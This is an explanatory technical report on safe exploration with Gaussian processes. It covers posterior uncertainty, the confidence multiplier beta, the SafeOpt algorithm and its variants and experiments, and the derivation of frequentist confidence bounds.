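# Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes: Local Uncertainty and the Global Confidence Multiplier

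## What does a Gaussian process measure, and what does its user still have to choose?

Safe exploration is the problem of finding a good option by trial when some trials can do harm. An engineer tuning a robot's controller has to run the robot with each candidate setting to see how well it works, and a bad setting can damage the machine. A physician stimulating an injured spinal cord through implanted electrodes can learn what a stimulation pattern does only by applying it, and some patterns hurt. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tested their method on spinal cord stimulation and gave the problem the form that most later work uses. An unknown function f assigns a score to each option x, and a trial of x returns a noisy measurement of f(x). Every option tried must score at least h, a fixed safety threshold. The search starts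 from one or more options the user already knows to be safe.

Trials also take time and wear the hardware, so the user wants to learn a lot from few of them. The usual approach is Bayesian optimization, which fits a probability model to the results so far, uses it to pick the next trial, runs the trial, and updates the model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that tuned controllers this way on real hardware, and all but one used a Gaussian process as the model. Its tutorial example is a cart that balances a pole. One trial is a 30-second run with one candidate value of a feedback gain, and the score comes from the recorded motion.

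### Prediction and standard deviation

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Before any trial, the score at each option is a normally distributed random quantity under the model, usually with mean zero, and the scores at different options are correlated. The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

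which equals 1 when the two options coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance one must move before the function can change much. The kernel is where the user writes down the assumption that similar options give similar results. Without some assumption of this sort a measurement at one option would carry no information about any other, and no untried option could ever count as safe.

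Suppose the user has measured values y₁, …, y_t at options x₁, …, x_t. The standard formulas, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter "Regression" of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive in full, give a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for every option:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measured values, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured option, K is the table of kernel values among the measured options, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its value before any data, k(x, x), minus an amount that depends on how informative the measurements are about x. The square root of the variance, σ(x), is the posterior standard deviation.

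In this example, ℓ = 1 and σₙ = 0.1, and a single trial at x = 0 returns the value 2. The table lists the prediction and standard deviation at five options after this trial, and the standard deviation after a second trial at x = 1.

| Option x | μ(x), one trial | σ(x), one trial | σ(x), two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
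| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At the measured option, the standard deviation is about the size of the noise. Three length-scales away, it is back at 1, its value before any data, and the prediction is back at zero. The second trial cuts σ(0.5) from 0.48 to 0.19 because x = 0.5 now has a measured option on each side, while σ(3) hardly changes.

### Surprises do not widen it

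The last column needed the location of the second measurement but not its value, because the variance "does not depend on the observed targets, but only on the inputs" (Rasmussen and Williams). A user who always measures where σ(x) is largest can therefore plan the whole sequence of trials without evaluating f, as noted in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), the source of much of the theory in this field.

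This is awkward for safety. In the example, the model predicts 1.20 at x = 1. If the second trial instead returns −3, more than five standard deviations away, the prediction at x = 2 drops to −3.15, compared with 0.27 for a result of 1.2. The standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.74 in both cases. A person seeing the −3 would suspect that the function varies faster than the chosen kernel allows and would trust the model less in that neighborhood, but the formula for the standard deviation makes no such correction.

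All of this holds for a fixed kernel and a fixed noise level, but in practice people often fix neither. In the usual routine, described by Stenger and colleagues, the length-scale and noise level are re-estimated after each trial, typically by picking the values under which the observed measurements are most probable. A surprising result can then affect σ(x) indirectly. The result of −3 would push the estimate toward a shorter length-scale, which widens σ(x) between and beyond the measured points. With ℓ = 0.3 instead of 1, σ(0.5) after the first trial is 0.97, about double its earlier value. But the usual kernels have one length-scale for the whole range of options, so the new estimate changes σ(x) across that range, not only near the surprise. Stenger and colleagues also warn that the estimate can be poor when there are few trials. Re-estimation also takes the user outside the existing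 theory. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out that their safety bounds assume a correct kernel given in advance, and they leave the case of a kernel estimated from data as an open question.

### The margin

The simplest safety check subtracts a margin from the prediction and compares the result with the threshold. An option passes if

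μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

The margin is βσ(x), where β is the confidence multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the bounds in common use all have this product form. β is the same for every option, though in many of these bounds it changes from one trial to the next.

The margin has a local part, σ(x), and a global part, β. The kernel and the locations of past trials completely determine σ(x), which varies from option to option. β is a single number that scales all the margins in the same proportion. If the function is rougher than expected in one part of the range, a user who raises β to widen the margins there also widens them everywhere else.

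In the example, the choice of β strongly affects which options pass. With h = 0 and the table's values after one trial, x = 1 passes at β = 1, since 1.20 − 0.80 = 0.40. At β = 2 it fails, but x = 0.5 still passes. That option fails at β = 4. At β = 20 even x = 0 fails, although a trial there has just returned a score of 2, and exploration stops.

### Which probability?

The usual two standard deviations come from the normal distribution. If f were a random draw from the GP, its value at any one option would lie within 2σ(x) of μ(x) about 95 percent of the time. This is not enough for safety, for two reasons.

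A 95 percent band applies to one option at one moment, but a safe search relies on its bounds at many options after every trial. With twenty independent options, the chance that at least one value lies outside its band is 64 percent. Correlation between neighboring options lowers this chance, but the bounds still have to hold at all options and all times together.

The second reason concerns what is random. Under the Bayesian reading, the function itself is random. Suppose a factory makes robots whose score functions are random draws from the GP. A Bayesian guarantee of 95 percent holds on average across these robots. One robot's score function may have a sharp dip that is rare under the model, and for that robot the bounds may fail in nearly every run. Under the frequentist reading, the function is fixed but unknown, and only the measurement noise is random. The guarantee then applies separately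 to every function in a stated class, so whichever of these functions the robot has, the bounds hold in at least 95 percent of runs. Berkenkamp (2019), in a doctoral thesis on safe exploration, observes that the guarantee would hold even if an adversary picked the function from the class.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argue that safety guarantees in control must be frequentist because a controller has to work on the one system that exists. A survey of GPs in predictive control, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), agrees for robust guarantees. In favor of the Bayesian approach, it also notes that frequentist bounds typically cover a much smaller class of functions than a GP can produce, and that they become less effective as the kernel gets smoother. Srinivas and colleagues, who proved results of both kinds, state that neither contains the other. For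 one robot or one patient, a frequentist guarantee is clearly the right kind, but the user can have one only if they can justify the assumed class of functions.

### What goes into a frequentist guarantee

That class consists of the functions whose norm does not exceed a bound B. The function norm (in full, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS norm, written ‖f‖) is a single number for how large and how rough a function is, as measured by the kernel. It comes from building the function out of kernel bumps. If f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with weights αᵢ and centers xᵢ, then

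‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. Sharper changes require a larger norm. With the kernel of the example, a function that goes from 2 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 1 can have a norm as low as 2.0, while one that falls from 2 to −3 over the same distance has a norm of at least 5.7. With a shorter length-scale of 0.3, that minimum drops to 3.6. The meaning of B therefore depends on the kernel, which makes B hard to choose. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no present way to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Also, for kernels such as the squared exponential, on a continuous range of options, a random draw from the GP has infinite norm with probability one. Someone who took the GP literally as a description of f would therefore have to reject every finite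 B.

The Lipschitz constant L is a simpler limit on the same function. It caps the function's slope, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two options. If f(0) = 2 and L = 2, then f(0.5) is at least 1, with no probability model involved. L has the units of the problem, and Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest getting it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator. A bound on the norm also limits the slope (with the example's kernel, the slope can never exceed the norm), but the reverse does not hold. For example, the function |x| has L = 1, but its kink gives it infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel.

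Two numbers describe the measurement noise. The first, σₙ, is a model setting that appears in the GP formulas. The second, usually written R, limits how widely the real measurement errors can scatter, and the guarantee depends on it. Large errors must be at least about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The two numbers need not be equal, and the 2021 bounds of Fiedler and colleagues stay valid when they differ.

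Finally, the user picks the failure probability δ, which limits the chance that the confidence bounds fail for even one option at any time during the run. If the assumptions about the norm and the noise hold, a δ of 0.05 means that the bounds never fail in at least 95 percent of runs, not that one trial in twenty may be unsafe. If B is too small, δ no longer gives this guarantee. The formulas that compute β from B, R and δ also use the information gain, which measures how much the trials could reveal about f.

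### A warning about symbols

Older and newer papers use the same letters for different quantities. Srinivas and colleagues and Sui and colleagues write the margin as √β σ(x), so a β of 9 is a multiplier of 3. In both papers B bounds the squared norm, ‖f‖² ≤ B, although Sui and colleagues describe it in the text as a bound on the norm. The newer papers by Fiedler and co-authors multiply σ(x) by β directly and use the unsquared norm. Berkenkamp writes √β in the confidence bound but uses B to bound the unsquared norm. Many authors also write σ for the noise level and σ(x) for the standard deviation of the prediction.

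## How does SafeOpt decide which untried options are safe?

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. The algorithm keeps a set of options that count as safe, runs trials only inside that set, and uses each result to try to enlarge it. The user supplies a finite list of options, a kernel, a noise level, the threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L and a starting safe set S₀. The search could not begin without S₀. Before any data, a GP with the usual settings has the same prediction and uncertainty at every option, so it gives no reason to start at one rather than another.

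### The rules

At the start of each round, the GP gives each option x a confidence interval from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and SafeOpt keeps only the part that also lies inside all earlier intervals for x. For example, if an option's interval was [0.2, 1.4] after three trials and [0.1, 1.1] after four, SafeOpt now uses [0.2, 1.1]. The ends of the resulting interval are low(x) and up(x). Since low(x) can never fall, an option that enters the safe set never leaves it. Intersecting the intervals is harmless as long as every interval contains the true score. If one interval is wrong, later trials cannot correct the error, so a lower bound that was too high stays too high.

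The safe set then grows by a worst-case calculation. An option x′ enters it if some option x already in the set satisfies

low(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left side is the lowest score x′ could have if the true score at x were only low(x) and the function fell as steeply as L allows all the way to x′. With low(x) = 0.8, L = 2 and h = 0, every option within a distance of 0.4 from x is safe. The GP bounds the scores of options already in the safe set, and L extends those bounds to other options, so the test doesn't use the GP's own prediction at x′.

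Many safe options are not worth a trial, so SafeOpt picks out two useful kinds. An *expander* is a safe option x whose trial might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt checks this by supposing that the score at x is as high as up(x) and testing whether some option x′ outside the set would then pass, meaning up(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Expanders usually lie near the edge of the set. A *potential maximizer* is a safe option that might still be the best one, because up(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. An option with the interval [0.2, 0.9] is ruled out once another safe option has a lower bound of 1.

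SafeOpt tries the expander or potential maximizer with the widest interval, adds the result to the GP, and starts the next round. The user can stop when the intervals of all expanders and potential maximizers are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε, and then take the option with the highest lower bound.

The multiplier β affects nearly every step. A larger β lowers low(x), so fewer options enter the safe set. It also raises up(x), so more options remain potential maximizers and the search takes longer to rule out weak candidates. It hardly changes the ranking of options by interval width, because it stretches all the intervals in the same proportion.

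### What the theorem guarantees

A safe search cannot promise to find the best option overall. If the best option lies beyond a dip where scores fall below h, a search that starts on the near side has no safe way across. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best option that a safe search could reach. Suppose the search could learn the score of every option in a set S to within ε. It could then add every option x for which

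f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S.

Repeating this step from S₀ until nothing new enters gives the safely reachable set. The benchmark, f*, is the highest score in it.

The theorem has two parts, and with probability at least 1 − δ both hold together:

- Every option that SafeOpt tries scores at least h.
- From trial t* onward, the option with the highest lower bound scores at least f* − ε.

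In this report's notation, t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β²γ) ≥ C·(N + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σₙ²).

Here β and γ take their values at trial t, and N is the number of options that a safe search could reach if it learned every score exactly. The formula shows that the search eventually succeeds, but it is too loose for planning how many trials to run. With σₙ = 0.1, 100 reachable options and ε = 0.1, the right side is about 17,500, so the guarantee would require at least that many trials even if β²γ were only 1. The 2015 experiments ran for 100 to 300 trials.

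The second part holds because repeated trials keep narrowing the expanders' intervals while the safe set stays the same. Once all of these intervals are narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the set or nothing reachable is left to add. The same reasoning applies to the potential maximizers.

The theorem assumes that every option in S₀ is safe, that the slope of f never exceeds L, and that the squared norm of f is at most B. The noise must be bounded and average zero whatever has happened before, and β must come from a formula of Srinivas and colleagues that combines B, γ and δ. Sui and colleagues note that every function on a finite list of options has a finite norm if the kernel is flexible enough to fit any set of values. It is still difficult to know a value of B that bounds the squared norm.

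SafeOpt's safety depends on the Lipschitz constant L, and an L that is too small can let an unsafe option into the safe set. It does not depend on expanders or maximizers, because any rule for picking options would be equally safe if it stayed inside the safe set.

### Simulated functions, films and rats

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB, from Srinivas and colleagues, always tries the option with the highest upper bound and ignores the threshold. Safe-UCB also picks the option with the highest upper bound, but only from the safe set, which it builds exactly as SafeOpt does.

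The first test used 100 functions drawn from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid, which satisfied the assumptions by design. The team ran the algorithms from 100 random safe starting points on each function, with 100 trials per run, and estimated L from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same GP. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely fell below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so in a number of its trials. SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes neglected options at the edge of the safe set because their scores were low, so it never found the better region beyond them.

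The film test used MovieLens-100k, a data set of ratings from 1 to 5 that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. In each trial, an algorithm recommended a film to a user, and the measurement was the rating the user had given it. The threshold was the mean of all ratings. To build the GP, the team described each film by 20 numbers computed from other users' ratings, and estimated from those users how tastes typically vary. Each algorithm could recommend only films the user had rated, for up to 300 trials.

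For one user, the starting safe set was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt or Safe-UCB. Those two very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films.

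The spinal cord test used recordings from rats with spinal injuries. Each option was a placement of the positive and negative electrodes, described by four numbers, and the score was the muscle activity that the stimulation triggered. The team fitted a squared-exponential kernel to 351 stimulations covering 126 placements. The results were similar to those for films. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe placement, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set and had nearly equal average scores.

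These results are good evidence that restricting trials to the safe set works, since both algorithms that did so avoided nearly all unsafe trials. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because Fiedler and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper does not report its exact settings, and they infer from its descriptions that its experiments used a rule of thumb to set the multiplier.

StageOpt, a later method that Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) presented in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first enlarges the safe set and then searches it for the best option. They used it to choose electrode patterns for one tetraplegic patient in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. It chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 rounds its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region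 by then. These results are encouraging, but they come from one patient, and the estimate of the safe region's extent rests on the physicians' judgment.

### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt's user has to supply L as well as a kernel, although the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. The original 2015 SafeOpt paper suggests that the algorithm could also admit any option whose own lower bound is at least h, and that in practice a user could rely on this check alone, which doesn't require L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) uses only this check, so an option x is safe if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. This report calls it the GP-only rule.

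Potential maximizers work as before, but expanders need a new definition, since there is no L to extend a good result to nearby options. For each safe option x, the algorithm adds an imaginary noiseless trial with result up(x), recomputes the GP, and checks whether any new option would pass the safety test. Doing this for every safe option takes a lot of computing. The algorithm avoids most of this by checking only safe options with wider intervals than every potential maximizer, in order of decreasing width, and stopping at the first expander. The checks it skips could not change which option is chosen that round.

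In a test on a small quadrotor, SafeOpt tuned two gains of the controller that moves it one meter sideways. It chose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some certain to cause a crash. With a fixed confidence multiplier of 2, none of its 30 trials fell below the safety threshold, and it found a controller that was much smoother and faster than the starting one. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with the pair where the GP was most uncertain, and that pair makes the quadrotor unstable.

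Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, prove that the GP-only rule keeps every trial safe with probability at least 1 − δ, given a valid β, but they note that it is hard to prove that the search will explore everything it could safely reach. They also stop intersecting intervals over time. The convergence proof needs that step, but dropping it lets an option leave the safe set when new data lower its bound.

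The variant without L still assumes a limit on the function's slope, but it relies entirely on the kernel for that limit. The team therefore set the length-scale and noise level before the experiments and kept them fixed throughout. Fiedler and colleagues note that this variant is popular in robotics but leave it out of their study because, they argue, an algorithm should use a known slope limit when there is one.

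### Several constraints

A single score often cannot express both performance and safety, so the 2021 paper models each safety requirement as a separate function with its own threshold, alongside the performance score. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, treats an option as safe only if it passes the check for every requirement. It then tries the expander or potential maximizer with the widest confidence interval on any of the functions.

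A quadrotor experiment showed the need for more than one safety requirement. The team tuned a more aggressive controller, scored it by its tracking error, and set a safety threshold on that score alone. The search moved toward ever faster responses, which amplify sensor noise, and the quadrotor crashed. The score had given little warning because it kept improving until control failed, then dropped abruptly. The GP's smoothness assumption rules out such a drop. When the team added a second requirement, that the quadrotor never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second, the search stopped before violating either limit. The safety guarantee covers only the functions that the user thought to measure, and only if those functions are as smooth as the kernel assumes.

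SafeOpt compares interval widths across functions, so if performance has a much larger scale than safety, the performance intervals will usually be the widest and will dominate the choice of trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions. StageOpt avoids the comparison by finishing its expansion of the safe set before it optimizes. In simulations where the safety scores varied a tenth as much as the performance score, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached the best option sooner.

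Recent papers still use SafeOpt's basic design. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps its two kinds of candidate and its widest-interval rule, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses SafeOpt-MC to tune a communication network.

### One measurement, several multipliers

For a single trial, the size of the safe set under the GP-only rule can be worked out exactly. The kernel, the noise variance of 0.01 and the threshold of 0 are those of the earlier example, but the trial at x = 0 now returns 1. Writing k for exp(−x²/2), the GP formulas become

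μ(x) = k / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k² / 1.01,

and x is safe if k/1.01 is at least β times the square root of 1 − k²/1.01. Moving away from 0 lowers the prediction and raises the uncertainty, so the safe options form an interval around 0. The table gives its radius. The next column shows how far the safe set extends to the right if a second trial, at its right edge, also returns 1. For comparison, the last column gives the radius after one trial under the original rule with L = 1.

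| β | GP-only rule, radius after one trial | GP-only rule, right edge after two trials | Original rule with L = 1, radius after one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 10 | none | none | 0 (starting option only) |

The GP-only rule certifies no option as safe once β exceeds about 9.95. At x = 0 the prediction is 0.990 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so a margin of 9.95 standard deviations equals the prediction. The 2021 version of the algorithm still keeps the starting options in the safe set, so the search could repeat the trial at 0 and narrow the interval there.

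Repeating the trial at 0 enlarges the radius only up to a limit. If the measurements there keep averaging 1, the radius approaches √ln(1 + 1/β²), which is close to 1/β for large β. For β = 5 the limit is 0.198, only slightly more than the 0.17 after a single trial. Endless trials at 0 remove the uncertainty there, but some uncertainty remains at neighboring options, and β multiplies it.

A large β can stop the search entirely when the list of options is finite. If the options lie 0.2 apart, then after one trial at 0 SafeOpt adds two new options on each side to the safe set with β = 2, and one on each side with β = 3. With β = 5 it adds none, and repeating the trial won't help even if it returns 1 every time, because the safe radius never reaches 0.2.

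The original rule works better here because β multiplies only the uncertainty at options already in the safe set. With β fixed at either 2 or 5, repeating the trial at 0 shrinks that uncertainty toward zero, and the radius grows toward 1. However, the user has to know L. If the true slope can reach 5, the correct L reduces the radius's limit to 0.2, and keeping L = 1 could lead the search to try unsafe options.

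The threshold h matters as much as β. Berkenkamp and colleagues found that they could not set it equal to the starting controller's performance, because no neighboring option would then pass. In the example with β = 2, even the measured option fails if h is above 0.79. If h is very low, the check can pass too many options. With h = −3 and β = 2, every option would pass before the first trial, since a prediction of 0 less a margin of 2 is above −3. The check's caution therefore also depends on the kernel's variance and the GP's starting prediction.

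Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative bounds slow SafeOpt considerably. Under the GP-only rule, they can also stop it. In the example, raising β from 2 to 5 cuts the reach of the first two trials from 1.02 to 0.37, and on the coarser list of options the search never leaves its starting point.

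## Why is there a single multiplier, and why is its theoretical value so large?

The multiplier β comes from a short inequality that bounds a GP's prediction error. Without measurement noise, β equals the function norm. The published formulas give much larger values, partly because they must also account for noise at every option and after every trial, and partly because each proof uses loose bounds.

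### The bound without noise

Functions built from kernel bumps have an inner product, much as arrows in space do. If f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) and g = Σⱼ cⱼ k(·, zⱼ), it is

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ).

The norm is the special case ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. If g is a single bump of height 1 centered at x, the double sum reduces to Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), which is f(x). So the value of f at x is the inner product of f with the bump at x.

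The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and without noise the measurements are the true values: μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f(xᵢ). The prediction error is therefore an inner product too:

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, rₓ⟩, with rₓ = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ).

The function rₓ is what remains of the bump at x after subtracting the best imitation of it by bumps at the measured options. Multiplying out its norm gives ‖rₓ‖² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x), which is exactly σ²(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms, so

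|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ(x).

The norm describes the whole function, so it is the same for every x, and only σ(x) varies from option to option. A user who knows that ‖f‖ ≤ B can therefore use the margin βσ(x) everywhere, with β = B.

Before any trial, μ(x) = 0 and σ(x) = 1 under the kernel of the earlier examples, so the inequality becomes |f(x)| ≤ B. If B = 1, the user has already assumed that every score lies between −1 and 1, so a margin of 3 adds no information.

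### One norm for the whole function

Cauchy-Schwarz is an equality only if f is a multiple of rₓ. Such a function has the largest error its norm allows at x, but its errors elsewhere are a smaller fraction of the margin. Suppose the only measured option is x = 0, and a function has the largest error its norm allows at x = 2. With the example's kernel, its error is 61 percent of the margin at x = 3 and only 2 percent at x = −2. A function can also have equally large errors at several options far from each other and from the data, but these can reach only about 71 percent of the margin at each of two options, or a third at each of nine. The formula still uses the full margin at every option, because the user does not know where the function's errors are largest.

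The data rule out some of these worst cases. The function rₓ is zero at every measured option, so a multiple of it cannot explain a measurement of 1. Fitting the data takes up part of the norm. Without noise, the prediction μ is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the measurements, and ‖μ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. The difference f − μ is orthogonal to μ, so the squared norms add up, and

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y).

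With B = 2 and one measurement of 1, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.73. If the measurement is 2, the multiplier falls to 0, because the only function of norm 2 with that value at x = 0 is a bump of height 2. A measurement of 2.1 would prove that B is too small. For noise-free data, the resulting bound is the best possible at any one option, since some function in the class reaches it.

The noisy counterpart appears inside a proof by Srinivas and colleagues. The quantity under the root becomes

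‖f‖² − yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y + Σᵢ εᵢ² / σₙ²,

where the εᵢ are the measurement errors. The user cannot see the errors, and their sum of squares keeps growing, so the proof has to bound the last two terms together. In doing so it drops a helpful negative term, and the final formula gives no credit for what the measurements have explained.

### Noise

With noise, each measurement is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, and the prediction error has two parts. One is the error the GP would make if the measurements were exact, which is at most Bσ(x). The other is the effect of the measurement errors on the prediction, Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ.

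This second part varies with x through the weights. The usual proofs remove that dependence by applying Cauchy-Schwarz again:

|Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ| ≤ σ(x) · N / σₙ, with N² = εᵀK(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ε.

The number N measures how much the errors can distort the whole prediction, and it does not depend on x. Adding the two parts gives β = B + N/σₙ. A single multiplier therefore covers noise too, for every option at once, even when the options form a continuous range.

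The inequality can greatly overestimate the effect of measurement noise. In the example, after one trial at x = 0 with σₙ = 0.1, that measurement has a weight of 0.011 in the prediction at x = 3, so an error of 0.1 in the measurement moves the prediction there by 0.0011. The inequality allows for a shift of 0.995, about 900 times as much, because σ(x) is large far from the data, where measurement noise has little effect.

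### All options and all times

The user never sees N, so the theory has to find a number that N stays below with high probability, after every trial.

For a finite list of options and a function drawn at random from the GP, there is a simpler route, the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Given the data, f(x) is normally distributed around μ(x), and the chance that it lies more than βσ(x) away is at most exp(−β²/2). With n options, the chance of at least one failure is at most n times that. To cover the whole run, Srinivas and colleagues give round t the share 6δ/(π²t²) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ, and the multiplier is

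β = √(2 ln(n t² π² / (6δ))).

Here t is the number of the coming trial, so t = 2 after one measurement. With δ = 0.05 and 100 options, β is 4.4. It rises to 5.3 with 10,000 options, and to 5.9 with 100 options after 100 trials. A band for one option at one trial needs 1.96. Covering many options for an unlimited number of trials therefore makes the band two or three times as wide, because the number of options and the trial count enter the formula only through a logarithm. Even this formula was cautious in practice. When Srinivas and colleagues tested it on simulated functions, the search did better with β² divided by five, which cuts the multiplier by more than half.

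This argument needs a random function. The frequentist formulas, where f is fixed, work with N instead, and the information gain takes the place of the number of options. For trials at given options, the information gained about f under the model is

I = ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²),

where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. One trial at x = 0 gains ½ ln 101 = 2.31. Repeating it gains only 0.34 more, while a second trial at x = 1 gains 2.08. The maximum information gain, γ, is the largest total that any t trials could reach.

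Information gain matters because noise can distort everything the measurements have determined. Many trials at one option determine little more than the function's value there, so noise can distort little else. Trials spread over a wide range determine many features of the function, and noise can distort each of them.

Finding γ exactly is hard when the list of options is long. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring where σ(x) is largest achieves at least 63 percent of γ, so γ is at most about 1.58 times the gain from that plan. They also show that γ grows no faster than about (ln t)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions. For the Matérn kernels, a family that allows rougher functions, their upper bound grows as a power of t.

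### The 2010 formula

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first frequentist formula of this kind:

β² = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ).

The term 2B² covers the unknown part of the function. The other term covers noise, which must never exceed σₙ in size, and its factor ln³(t/δ) makes the bound hold throughout the run. For each round, the proof assumes that the bound has held so far and uses this to limit how far the next measurement error can push the prediction. It then adds up the failure chances over all rounds. The factor 300 and the cube are large enough to make every step work. Srinivas and colleagues aimed to prove how fast a search improves in the long run, where constant factors do not matter, and they state that they did not optimize the constants.

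For the example, with γ = 2.31, δ = 0.05, t = 1 and B = 1, the formula gives a multiplier of 136. But the theorem pairs σ(x) after t trials with the formula's value for round t + 1, so the multiplier after one trial should use t = 2 and γ = 4.62, which gives 264. Raising B from 1 to 10 leaves it at 264 because the noise term is much larger than the norm term.

At the measured option, σ(0) is 0.0995, so the margin is 26, although a function of norm 1 always stays between −1 and 1. Under this formula, the user would have to repeat the trial at x = 0 more than 50,000 times to bring the margin there below 1. The original SafeOpt theorem relies on this formula.

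### Three smaller formulas

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the large constant and most of the logarithms:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here γ is the maximum for the trials already run. The noise no longer has to stay within a hard limit, only the looser one that R sets.

The improvement comes from a better way to cover all times. The proof builds a running quantity M that starts at 1, is never negative, and on average does not increase from one trial to the next, like a gambler's fortune in a game that never favors the gambler. A result known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. In its simplest form the quantity is

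M = exp(N² / (2R²)) / √det(I + K/σₙ²).

If M stays below 1/δ, then N stays below R√(2(I + ln(1/δ))), where I is the information gained. This one argument covers every round, so δ does not have to be divided among them. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their version for a modeled noise variance of σₙ² = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials. The extra 1 in their formula accounts for the 2/T.

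Fiedler and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a user who computes β after seeing the data does not need the worst-case γ. They kept the determinant for the trials actually run. In the corrected form that Fiedler and colleagues gave in 2024, the multiplier is

β = B + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(sK/σₙ² + sI) − 2 ln δ), where s is the larger of 1 and σₙ².

A still better bound had been sitting in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, on learning in linear control problems, which appeared in 2012. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, derived an equivalent result with a simpler proof and observed that the main papers in the field had missed the thesis. It gives

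β = B + (R/σₙ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/σₙ²) / δ)).

The multiplier can be written as B + (R/σₙ)√(2I + 2 ln(1/δ)). B accounts for what the measurements have not revealed, and R/σₙ corrects for any difference between the real and modeled noise. Under the root, I accounts for the distortions that noise can cause across all options, and ln(1/δ) sets the confidence level.

The 2024 paper omits the square root on the determinant when it prints the formula, but the next line rewrites the expression in a way that only works if the root is there. Whitehouse and colleagues include the root in both their main theorem and their algorithm's multiplier. Leaving it out is a safe mistake because it makes β larger, raising it from 4.26 to 4.90 in the example.

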